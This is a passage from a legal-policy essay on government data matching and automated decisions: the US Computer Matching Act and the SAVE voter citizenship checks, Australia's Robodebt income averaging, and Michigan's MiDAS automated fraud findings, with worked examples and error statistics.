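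Whether the research exclusion applies depends on what it means by "the specific data" of a project. If the phrase means only the joined records, the exclusion probably applies, because the state never consults them again. It does not apply if the phrase also covers a formula derived from those records. The first reading seems more natural. It would leave Marsh without the Act's protection when the state scores her, since by then the computer is reading only her form. If the state instead fetches a fresh federal record each time it uses the same model to score somebody, scoring involves a comparison of its own, and the Act applies on the broad view of single queries.

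Agencies can also buy scores. Marsh's welfare office, for example, might send her name to a company and receive a score of 83, calculated from credit files, old addresses and utility accounts. GAO and Ortiz both read the Act's definitions as excluding matches with commercial data. The Act's structure supports this reading. A matching agreement is a contract between a source agency and a recipient, source agencies are governments, and a "non-Federal agency" is a state or local body, so the Act gives the company no role in the agreement.

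There is some room to argue that the Act covers matching against private companies' records. It never defines "non-Federal records," and a credit bureau's files are not federal in the ordinary sense. The Act's definition of a matching program therefore seems to cover a federal agency that compares its own system of records with those files to decide who is eligible. A company may also come under the Act as a federal agency's contractor if it receives another agency's records and compares them for the agency that hired it. But under any reading, the Act does not cover a score that a state buys without using any federal records. If a federal agency buys and keeps a score, the Privacy Act's general standard still requires the records it uses to make decisions about people to be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair.

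The Act may fit a face match better than a risk score. Its definition of a record mentions fingerprints, voice prints and photographs as ways of identifying a person. If a benefits agency compares applicants' pictures with the State Department's passport photographs to find people claiming under two names, it is comparing records from two agencies to check eligibility. The comparison produces a similarity score rather than an exact match on a number, but the definition doesn't require an exact match.

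An agency could object that a group of records is a "system of records" only if staff retrieve information from it by name or by an identifier "assigned to the individual," and that a face is not assigned. This would matter little if staff also look up the passport files by name, as they surely do. The objection is stronger when an applicant photographs her driver's license and herself, and software compares the two pictures. Because she supplies both, the comparison may involve no federal system of records. An agency might also say that it is only confirming who she is, not whether she is eligible, although the effect on someone who fails the check is the same. If a private company holds the photographs, they raise the same problem as other commercial data. No court or OMB guidance appears to have settled any of these four cases.

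### The SAVE citizenship checks

The most important current dispute over the Act's reach concerns Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a DHS-run system that is not a learned system. Governments have used it since 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. In 2014, DHS officials told GAO that a web service fitting this description was not a matching program because it did not compare two complete systems of records.

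That defense became much harder to make in 2025. In March, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help states verify the citizenship of their voters. DHS and the Social Security Administration signed an agreement on May 15 and launched a new version of SAVE a week later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), identified three changes. SAVE could now search for people who have been citizens since birth. It could also use Social Security numbers and Social Security's records. Users previously needed a DHS number, which most Americans born in the country do not have. Finally, states could upload a file of many people at once instead of looking them up one at a time.

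Suppose that Marsh came to the United States from Ireland, got her Social Security card as a permanent resident in 2009 and became a citizen in 2016. To check her state's voter roll, an election official uploads a spreadsheet to SAVE with each voter's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number and the reason for the check. SAVE sends the data to be checked against Social Security's master file and gets back a citizenship code, along with whether the name, number and birth date match and whether the person is dead. The code "A" means a citizen, but Marsh's is probably still "B," for a noncitizen who may work.

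The code is out of date because people who become citizens don't have to tell Social Security until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit. DHS warned in internal privacy documents from July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could cause incomplete or false results.

If the state or Social Security has Marsh's DHS number, SAVE searches further immigration records, which may show her naturalization, and a person reviews the responses. If neither has the number, the automated search ends, and SAVE prompts the state to resubmit her case with it. Her election office has probably never had it. Under DHS's template agreement, the state is to contact any voter whom SAVE does not identify as a citizen and obtain proof of citizenship. Marsh then gets a letter, and she may lose her registration if she doesn't answer it.

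Social Security's citizenship data had led to errors before. A 2009 law let states use the data to check children applying for Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. GAO cites a policy analyst's account that in the first year Alabama wrongly identified more than 1,000 children, who would have lost out on benefits if nobody had verified the results.

The voter checks have had similar errors. In Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, about a quarter of the voters whom SAVE flagged had reportedly already proved their citizenship. The government had their proof before it sent the letters, so it did not need to ask for it again. In July 2026, ABC News's *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026) reported that officials in several states had found faulty data in SAVE's results. The most recent figure, from a study published on December 7, is that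 22 percent of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). The true share may be higher, since some citizens may never have replied or found their papers. Even at 22 percent, an official who canceled every flagged registration would be wrong more than one time in five.

The government responds that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen. The Supreme Court describes the tool in much the same way in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), saying that the portal either confirms that a person is a citizen or requests more information from the state. On this account, a flag is only a reason to inquire, and the letter is the inquiry. The argument is serious because even the 1988 Act lets an agency inquire about an unverified hit.

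However, the district court's more detailed account of the tool does not quite support the claim. After the further search, SAVE can return "Lawful Permanent Resident," which can only mean that the person is not a citizen. The court also found that states had canceled the registrations of some League members whom SAVE had wrongly identified as noncitizens. And when SAVE returns only a request for a missing number, the voter receives the same demand for proof as she would after a noncitizen result. If her registration ends when she fails to respond, the effect on her is the same whichever result the official saw.

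### The lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, several of its state and local groups, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. In November, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan initially refused to suspend the new SAVE system because they had not shown it would cause irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through SAVE, and voters began to lose their registrations. Texas joined the case to defend SAVE, and Travis County filed a brief supporting the challengers.

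On June 22, 2026, Judge Sooknanan set aside the 2025 version of SAVE. She held that the agencies had violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, and the Privacy Act's limits on sharing data without consent. The agencies had launched the system in May 2025 without the public notice the Privacy Act requires, and published notices only that autumn, after the suit had begun. She also found the overhaul arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act.

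These grounds were enough to decide the case, so she did not rule on the rest. In a footnote, she left undecided the challengers' claims under the 1988 Act and their claims that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act's accuracy rules. The largest dispute about government matching in years therefore produced no ruling on whether SAVE is a matching program.

The government asked for a stay so that it could keep using SAVE during its appeal. A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused, Martinez (2026) reported on September 5 in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*. On September 25, the Supreme Court granted the stay.

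The Court agreed that the challengers could probably sue. One League member in Louisiana had become a citizen, but Social Security's records did not show it, and she would probably have had to supply further proof. The Court counted the need to take such steps as an injury, which let the case go ahead. This is in tension with the argument that SAVE is only used to ask questions, because being asked for more proof was the source of the injury.

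But the Court thought the challengers would probably lose because of a 1996 immigration law, 8 U.S.C. § 1373. "Notwithstanding any other provision" of law, this statute forbids governments and officials to restrict anyone from sending DHS information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. The Court inferred that Congress had authorized DHS to request and receive the information, since otherwise a Social Security official would have to break either the 1996 law by refusing or the privacy laws by complying. The statute also requires DHS to answer states that want to verify someone's citizenship, and the Court added that without a stay the government could not use the tool it thought best for that task.

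Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She argued that the 1996 law bars only an "entity" or "official" from restricting disclosure, so it leaves in place the restrictions Congress itself wrote into statutes. The majority called this distinction "illusory," since an official who refuses a request by invoking a privacy law is also restricting disclosure. Jackson's reading is closer to the words about who must not restrict disclosure, but the majority's gives more force to "notwithstanding." The stay is only a prediction about the appeal, and the courts could still rule the other way.

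If a court reaches the 1988 Act, the challengers' main difficulty will be the purpose of the checks. The new SAVE easily meets the Act's other tests. A state can now run its whole voter roll against Social Security's master file, which is a computerized comparison even on DHS's narrow 2014 view. But a vote is not a payment, grant or loan, and the Act's definition of a federal benefit program does not mention elections. A court could therefore well hold that a voter check is not a matching program, even though the same check on the same person would be one if she were applying for food stamps.

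The challengers could respond that SAVE is one system, that it still serves benefit programs, and that some of its users sign matching agreements. Subsection (p) also bars "other adverse action," which might include canceling a registration. But the information must still come from a matching program, and the state asked about Marsh to check her vote.

The Supreme Court's reasoning would not necessarily defeat such a claim, because it concerns laws that restrict the flow of information to DHS. The 1988 Act restricts that flow by requiring a written agreement before an agency discloses records, so the 1996 law may override that requirement. The duty to verify still allows the information to flow and only limits what a state may do to Marsh once it has the result.

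## Robodebt: annual income treated as proof of fortnightly income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients using income figures that nobody had verified. The scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on income averaging. Software spread the pay an employer had reported for a long period, often a whole year, evenly over the fortnights in that period, then treated the result as the person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the debts at A$1.763 billion or more, about A$4,100 a person. The government collected about A$751 million of that.

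Catherine Holmes led a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, into the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Her overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compares Robodebt with how officials had previously handled the same kind of data.

### Before 2015

The tax office and Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, began matching pay records in a 2001 pilot, according to the privacy regulator, the OAIC. Employers reported each worker's yearly pay to the tax office, and a computer compared it with the income the worker had declared to Centrelink. Under the program's protocol, *Pay-As-You-Go (PAYG) Data Matching* (2004), staff first checked the person's file for an explanation of any discrepancy. If they found none, they wrote to the person, who had at least 14 days to reply and could send evidence of earnings. If that evidence was insufficient, staff could contact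 the employer.

In the years before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. When they could not settle a case with the recipient, they required the employer to supply more specific payment information. This comes close to what the 1988 US Act calls independent verification. Payroll records show what a worker received each payday, which a yearly total cannot.

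### What changed

In its May 2015 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these discrepancies. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years between July 2010 and June 2013. This would have taken its officers more than 40 years at the old rate.

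The department planned to work faster by no longer confirming income figures. It made the tax record its primary evidence of income and raised debts from it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients now had to disprove the debt. The department sent them a letter telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or their details did not explain it, the software averaged the employer's figure across fortnights and calculated what they owed, sometimes adding a 10 percent penalty. Officers had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

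The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people had to respond online, and it told compliance officers to direct people to the website. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a Centrelink whistleblower warned in January 2017 that the department did not let officers check automated results against evidence that the person or the employer had already provided.

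The department also went further back, requiring people to account for wages from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Holmes thought the department was wrong to assume that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies must contain a great deal of unclaimed debt. A discrepancy does not necessarily mean there was an overpayment, and officers had already taken the most promising 20,000 or so files from each of those years. The remaining files probably held less money and more false positives.

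It is unclear how many of the old discrepancies were real debts. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, wrote that only seven percent of discrepancies had previously led to debts. But the 866,857 cases come to about 289,000 a year, and 20,000 is about seven percent of that, so his figure may mostly reflect how many files officers had time to open.

Robodebt did not use a learned system. Its software followed fixed business rules, as the commission's chapter on automation explained in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. People wrote those rules, and the most important one was a simple division.

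### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a claimant named Liam Walsh packs fruit for 13 fortnights of the financial year and earns A$2,000 in each, or A$26,000 in all. When the season ends, he goes on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, earns nothing, and correctly reports this. His employer sends the tax office the A$26,000 total and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment, which the rules allowed. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets an average of A$1,000 per fortnight.

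| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | |
| Actual total | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged total | A$13,000 | A$13,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging moves A$13,000 of Walsh's wages into months when he had none. The yearly total is still right because the errors in the two halves of the year cancel out. But Walsh drew benefit only in the half when he had no wages, so only the income wrongly placed there counts against him.

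Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) Earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut Walsh's payment by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,850. A 10 percent penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, although Walsh owes nothing.

The department had correctly identified the man, his employer and the amount, but it had not confirmed the period in which he received the money, one of the three facts the American Act requires an agency to check. If the employer had given the correct dates, the software would have split the A$26,000 into A$2,000 for each of the 13 fortnights he worked, recorded nothing for the rest, and found no debt. An officer could have gotten those dates from the employer, as officers did before 2015.

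Correct dates would not protect everyone, because many people on benefits work irregular hours. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favor. Under the same invented rule, a waitress who earns A$200 every second fortnight and reports none of it would be overpaid A$50 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$650 over the year. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, so the software would find no overpayment. Averaging is reliable only for people who earned the same amount in every fortnight between the employer's dates, and the department could not know who they were without more detailed pay records.

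A truthful answer could also lead to a false debt. The website showed people an employer's name and a total for a period and asked them to confirm it. Walsh earned A$26,000 that year, so he might well have confirmed the figure. The department did not warn people that it would then average the total.

### The people who did not answer

In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most people it wrote to. It went ahead without a proper evaluation. In September 2016 it moved from a limited release to about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. By January 27, 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

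A person's failure to reply was weak evidence that they had been overpaid. The department wrote to former recipients at the postal addresses or online accounts in its old records, and many had moved or no longer checked those accounts. Others did not understand what the department wanted. Some first heard of their debts from a debt collector. People who received a debt notice could not work out how the department had reached the figure, because the notice did not explain it. The software made other errors too. For example, it could count the same wages twice when it failed to recognize two versions of an employer's name as the same business.

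The government recovered the money from people's benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Holmes noted that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide. The department sometimes reviewed the case of a person who died, but it did not review the whole system in response to these deaths.

### The legal advice

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on actual income in each fortnight, so the department could not choose a different period. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

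In February 2015, Human Services officials told Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop it and work on the necessary changes. By March 3, a draft proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and that the plan would not change how officials assessed income. The draft did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers during the preparation of the cabinet submission. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

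The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, began investigating in early 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote, without citing any statute or case, that Human Services could average income "as a last resort" if someone had not supplied better information.

The Ombudsman pressed for the department's earlier advice, which contradicted the new opinion. Officials then explained that Human Services had changed the plan after 2014 to let recipients correct the tax data. Holmes found this untrue, because the plan had always included a chance to correct the data. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found too little admissible evidence to prove beyond reasonable doubt that either Wilson or Withnell had committed an offense. In April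 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report for the next two years.

### The officials' defense

Officials also defended the scheme publicly, mainly by arguing that they asked people about their income first and averaged annual income only when they received no better information. Austaxpolicy records the government's statement that Robodebt did not "change how income was assessed or how debts were calculated."

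That argument has some merit. Walsh, unlike the department, knows when he packed fruit. If recipients could keep overpayments by ignoring letters, honest people who replied would be worse off than dishonest people who did not. Even the 2004 protocol let Centrelink suspend the payments of people who failed to respond.

Suspending a payment puts pressure on a person to answer, whereas a debt is a claim about what he earned years ago. His silence does not change what he earned or show which fortnights he worked. The department could legally require employers to provide that information, and had done so before 2015. Averaging was the last resort only because the department had stopped doing this.

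Many people also could not correct the figures because they never got the letter, and others could no longer find a payslip from five years before. The letters told recipients that they needed to respond, but did not invoke any of the legal powers that would have required them to. The penalty had even less support, because the department could impose it only after concluding that a person had unlawfully failed to report a change in income, and an average cannot show that income changed.

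### Amato and the end of averaging

In a number of cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, set aside debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of them. In 2018 one member relied on an article by Carney, who had once sat on the tribunal. That decision prompted Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz, which advised in an August draft that officials could not use averaged tax data to decide entitlement. Social Services did not obtain a final version or act on the draft.

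Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers warned in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt because she had not earned a consistent fortnightly income. Human Services recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged data could not prove that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The government changed its position because of this advice. On November 19 the minister announced that officials would no longer raise debts from averages alone. Later that month the government formally settled the second case, *Amato*,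 and accepted a court declaration that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that someone owed a debt.

### The settlements

Recipients began a class action, *Prygodicz*, on the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose their claim for repayment. The government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It settled the remaining claims for about A$112 million. Murphy (2021) approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

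The royal commission brought out thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. These supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2024, two class members sought to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to a second settlement in 2025.

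On June 23, 2026, Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had paid money toward an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognized psychiatric illness. A person close to someone who died can also claim for such an illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, and The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the savings promised from the whole 2015 package.

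The settlement pays nothing to people whose debts the department calculated from income details they sent in reply to its letter, because the department had not averaged their income. One class member objected that these people had done nothing wrong and should be compensated for their "pain and anguish". Beach said he understood the point but considered the exclusion fair.

### The Act that did not apply

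Australia already had a statute on matching tax and welfare records, the *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2016). Under the version in force in July 2016, shortly before the full rollout, an agency considering cutting a benefit or recovering an overpayment even partly because of a match under the Act first had to send the person written notice of the information and the proposed action. The person had 28 days to object, in writing or orally, and the agency had to wait until the person responded or the period ended. An exception covered cases in which the notice would prejudice a criminal investigation.

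The Act also sets time limits. A match can use tax data from only the previous four financial years. An agency must destroy a result within 90 days unless it has decided to act on it or investigate, and it must begin any action within 12 months unless a senior official extends the time.

The Act's provisions on verification are much weaker. The agencies may agree to test a sample of results and adjust the algorithm if the sample looks wrong. Like Richard Kusserow's proposal in the United States, this leaves results outside the sample unchecked. The Act itself does not require anyone to confirm the facts about each person, although it allows the Information Commissioner to issue further binding rules.

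The 1990 Act did not cover Robodebt. The 2004 protocol states that the pay-record program was "NOT part of" the program under that Act. The OAIC explains that the Act regulates matching that uses tax file numbers, which identify individual taxpayers. The protocol's list of data from the tax office does not include those numbers, and Centrelink matched people by name and date of birth. The program followed voluntary privacy guidelines instead.

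The protocol lists three matches that Centrelink ran with tax office data. One fell under the 1990 Act and gave people a statutory right to 28 days' notice, but the pay-record match did not. Centrelink had a practical reason to match pay records, because they could reveal people who had never filed a tax return. But as with the American Act, a person's protection depended on how the agency designed the match, even though an error could harm them just as much under either program.

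If the Act had applied, it would have changed Robodebt but probably not stopped it. In July 2015, the four-year limit would have ruled out tax records from 2010–11, the first year the scheme covered. Someone like Walsh would also have learned from the notice that the department proposed to recover an overpayment, and might have thought harder before confirming his yearly total. But the Act only required the agency to post the notice to his last known address. If he had moved, the 28 days would have passed, and nothing in the Act would have prevented the department from using an average; the legal obstacle to that was in the Social Security Act.

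The voluntary guidelines did not help much either. Holmes found that by the time of Robodebt, the protocol no longer accurately described what the department did with the data. The tax office had taken no specific steps to make sure every use was lawful. She concluded there was "a serious question" whether the office had lawfully disclosed the information.

### Reform after the commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government seek legal advice on its data exchanges with the tax office and review the protocols for its matching programs. It also recommended that the government consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their automated processes in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules and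 algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. The commission had asked the government only to consider the two changes on automation, so accepting those recommendations did not commit it to making either change. According to BTW Media, a government update in March 2026 still listed the legal framework and auditing work as ongoing, so neither recommendation had become law by then. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, argues that individuals now have better legal protections and remedies but that law reform has not adequately dealt with systemic harms.

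Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt early, because any welfare lawyer who read that the software divided yearly pay by 26 could have seen the conflict with a law based on fortnightly income. But neither recommendation on automation would require an agency to confirm the facts about a particular person before it acts. Walsh still relies for that protection on the Social Security Act and the declaration in *Amato*, which prevent the department from treating an average as proof of what he earned.

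## MiDAS: fraud decided by a questionnaire

Robodebt's software decided how much people owed, and Michigan's also decided whether they had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search claimants' records for discrepancies, find people guilty of fraud and collect penalties from them. MiDAS ran on logic trees, or chains of if-then rules, which the agency supplied and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded, so it was not a learned system. In the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." Like other checks that a state runs on its own records, MiDAS probably fell outside the 1988 Act.

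### The flag

Khadija Cole, who later sued, drew unemployment benefits from March 1 to June 28, 2014. The agency opened two fraud cases against her, a smaller one over vacation pay in a single week and a larger one covering the 13 weeks from April 5 to June 28. Cole says the larger case came from income spreading, Michigan's version of the averaging in Robodebt.

Employers reported wages to the agency quarterly, but benefits depend on a claimant's weekly earnings, so MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13. Pay from a job that began in March could therefore make benefits drawn in January look improper.

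The agency's notice to Cole listed wages of $733.45 for each of the 13 weeks, which implies a quarterly total of $9,534.85. The identical figures could come from spreading that total evenly across the quarter or from a steady salary, and only a week-by-week payroll record could show which. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended spreading wages only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Australian officials similarly defended averaging as a last resort.

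### The questionnaire

On February 12, 2015, more than seven months after Cole's last benefit week, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. According to the agency's records, it also emailed her, telling her to check the account. Cole says she received neither the email nor the questionnaire.

The form mentioned "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" but not the facts that had raised it. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. MiDAS ignored the answer "no." The next question was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and none of the eight answers offered was that she qualified. Judge Alice Batchelder describes what followed from each answer in her partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

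| Response to the second question | Automatic result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Someone else reported for me, or filed my claim | Fraud |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |
| My pay had not arrived when I reported, or I gave net pay instead of gross | Overpayment by mistake |
| I did not understand how to report, or thought my employer did it | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | None; the case left the automatic process |

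A claimant who qualified for benefits and needed the money could truthfully choose the first answer, and MiDAS would determine that she had committed fraud. The form had space for a written explanation, but the software ignored anything written there unless she had also chosen "Other."

The agency's older forms gave better notice. In September 2012 a claimant, Hyon Pak, received one that warned him of a fraud finding and told him that, according to his employer, he had failed to report to work. He wrote back with his side. In March 2021 Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed Pak's claim, partly because that form had given him adequate notice (*Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). CSG had advised the agency to make the form even clearer by putting fraud in the title and stating how much money was at stake. The agency instead adopted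 multiple-choice answers that MiDAS could process.

Software that cannot read a handwritten explanation needs multiple-choice answers, but the questionnaire can still give the claimant the facts. MiDAS could fill in a claimant's employer, weeks and wages, and did so in the notices it sent after finding fraud.

Cole did not reply, and on February 26, two weeks after posting the questionnaire, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. An employee had opened the case, but the computer then moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programs, later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from a failure to respond.

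### The bill

MiDAS calculated that Cole had received $362 too much in each of the 13 weeks, for a total of $4,706. It added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824, which brought the amount owed to $23,530. Interest ran at 1 percent a month. Most states charged a fraud penalty of 10 to 15 percent, according to Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency.

She had 30 days to appeal, but says she first heard of the finding in the summer of 2016, when a statement of debt came in the mail. That October she filed for bankruptcy. In March 2017, while that case was pending, she admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. Because of the admission, her case is not a proven false positive, though people settling a debt have reasons to sign that have little to do with whether they lied.

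When people did not pay, MiDAS had the IRS and the state divert their tax refunds to the agency. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages. The agency took $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, by these two methods between May 2014 and July 2016. It had mailed her notices to an address where she no longer lived. Anyone who did get a notice could call the number on it, but Michigan's Auditor General found that the agency left more than 90 percent of those calls unanswered.

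The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS began, according to *Automated Stategraft*, a 2024 case study by Kohl, a law professor who had represented some of the accused.

### Overpayment and intent

MiDAS determined that the agency had overpaid Cole and that she had meant to deceive it. Wage records can help establish an overpayment if they cover the right weeks, but they don't show what a claimant knew or intended. Lawson found that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether anyone had intentionally misled the agency. It inferred intent from a claimant's failure to respond or from a box checked on a form.

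Theresa Martin's case shows how poor that inference could be. Martin worked part-time while drawing benefits in 2013. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but she had to report her income weekly, so she divided each paycheck in half. Her employer reported her actual earnings for each week, which did not match her figures. According to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), she had collected about $2,000 in benefits, and the agency billed her for almost $9,000. When the case reached a hearing in April 2016, a judge dismissed it almost immediately. She then struggled to recover $5,200 she had already paid.

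Martin had spread her pay evenly over two weeks because she lacked a better figure, and the agency counted this as evidence of fraud. The agency also spread pay evenly, over 13 weeks, as a matter of policy.

A weekly payroll record would have shown whether Martin was overpaid. Showing fraud would have required asking her how she arrived at her numbers, and her answer would have cleared her.

### What the reviews found

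The most famous statistic about MiDAS, a 93 percent error rate, comes from a review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. Batchelder credits the review to the Auditor General, but the agency says it reviewed more than 20,000 such cases itself in 2016, and these are probably the same ones. The Associated Press (2017) correctly limited the figure to findings made by the computer, but Kohl applies it to all of the more than 60,000 fraud findings from the MiDAS period.

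The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later published fuller interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017). Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, released the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
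|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator, final total | 22,589 | 44% |

The final totals cover 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. Based on the percentages, the agency reversed about 34,200 of the computer's findings and 9,900 of those that an investigator had handled, or 70 percent of these cases. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the Auditor General, only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with good defenses are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure is weak evidence about everyone else.

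A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent. Reviewers reversed findings that rested on spread wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers would not cooperate. Some claimants whose findings were reversed may have worked while drawing benefits, but the agency had never shown that they did.

In August 2017 the Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. This seems to conflict with the May figures, in which averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of reversals, but those figures cover only cases with some staff involvement. The computer alone decided more than three-quarters of all the reversed cases, and in those the mistake may more often have been about intent.

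### Adding a person late

The error rate was 85 percent for cases decided automatically and 44 percent for cases sent to an investigator. The investigators may account for only part of that difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. For instance, choosing "Other" on the questionnaire took a case out of the automatic process, so the investigators' cases may have included more people who had replied and explained themselves. The agency could have decided those cases more accurately because it had better evidence, even without an investigator.

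Even at face value, a 44 percent reversal rate is terrible for fraud findings that a person had handled. The reasons for the reversals help explain the rate. Besides the 72 percent that rested on averaged wages, 15 percent happened because reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, nobody had considered information that arrived after the original decision. An investigator who opened a file and saw $733.45 beside every week could not have told from the file alone that the figure was an average of uneven pay. Lawson also found that staff who made fraud determinations themselves could use the same logic trees as the computer.

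The 2017 reviewers were also human and worked for the same agency, but they reached different results, largely because they required weekly wage figures and tried to contact claimants. A person brought in late will correct errors only if she can gather new evidence and is free to disagree with the computer. CSG had recommended human review of MiDAS's proposed decisions, but its version would have discouraged disagreement by requiring examiners to get a manager's approval before departing from the system's recommendation.

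### The shutdown and the 2017 settlement

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September a Department of Labor official warned her that an automated system could not make fraud findings, and that each finding required a complete investigation and a prior chance to rebut the allegations. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. In November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal law, partly because its questionnaires and notices did not clearly state why it suspected people.

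Michigan's statute already required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and Lawson later observed that MiDAS was clearly not one of them.

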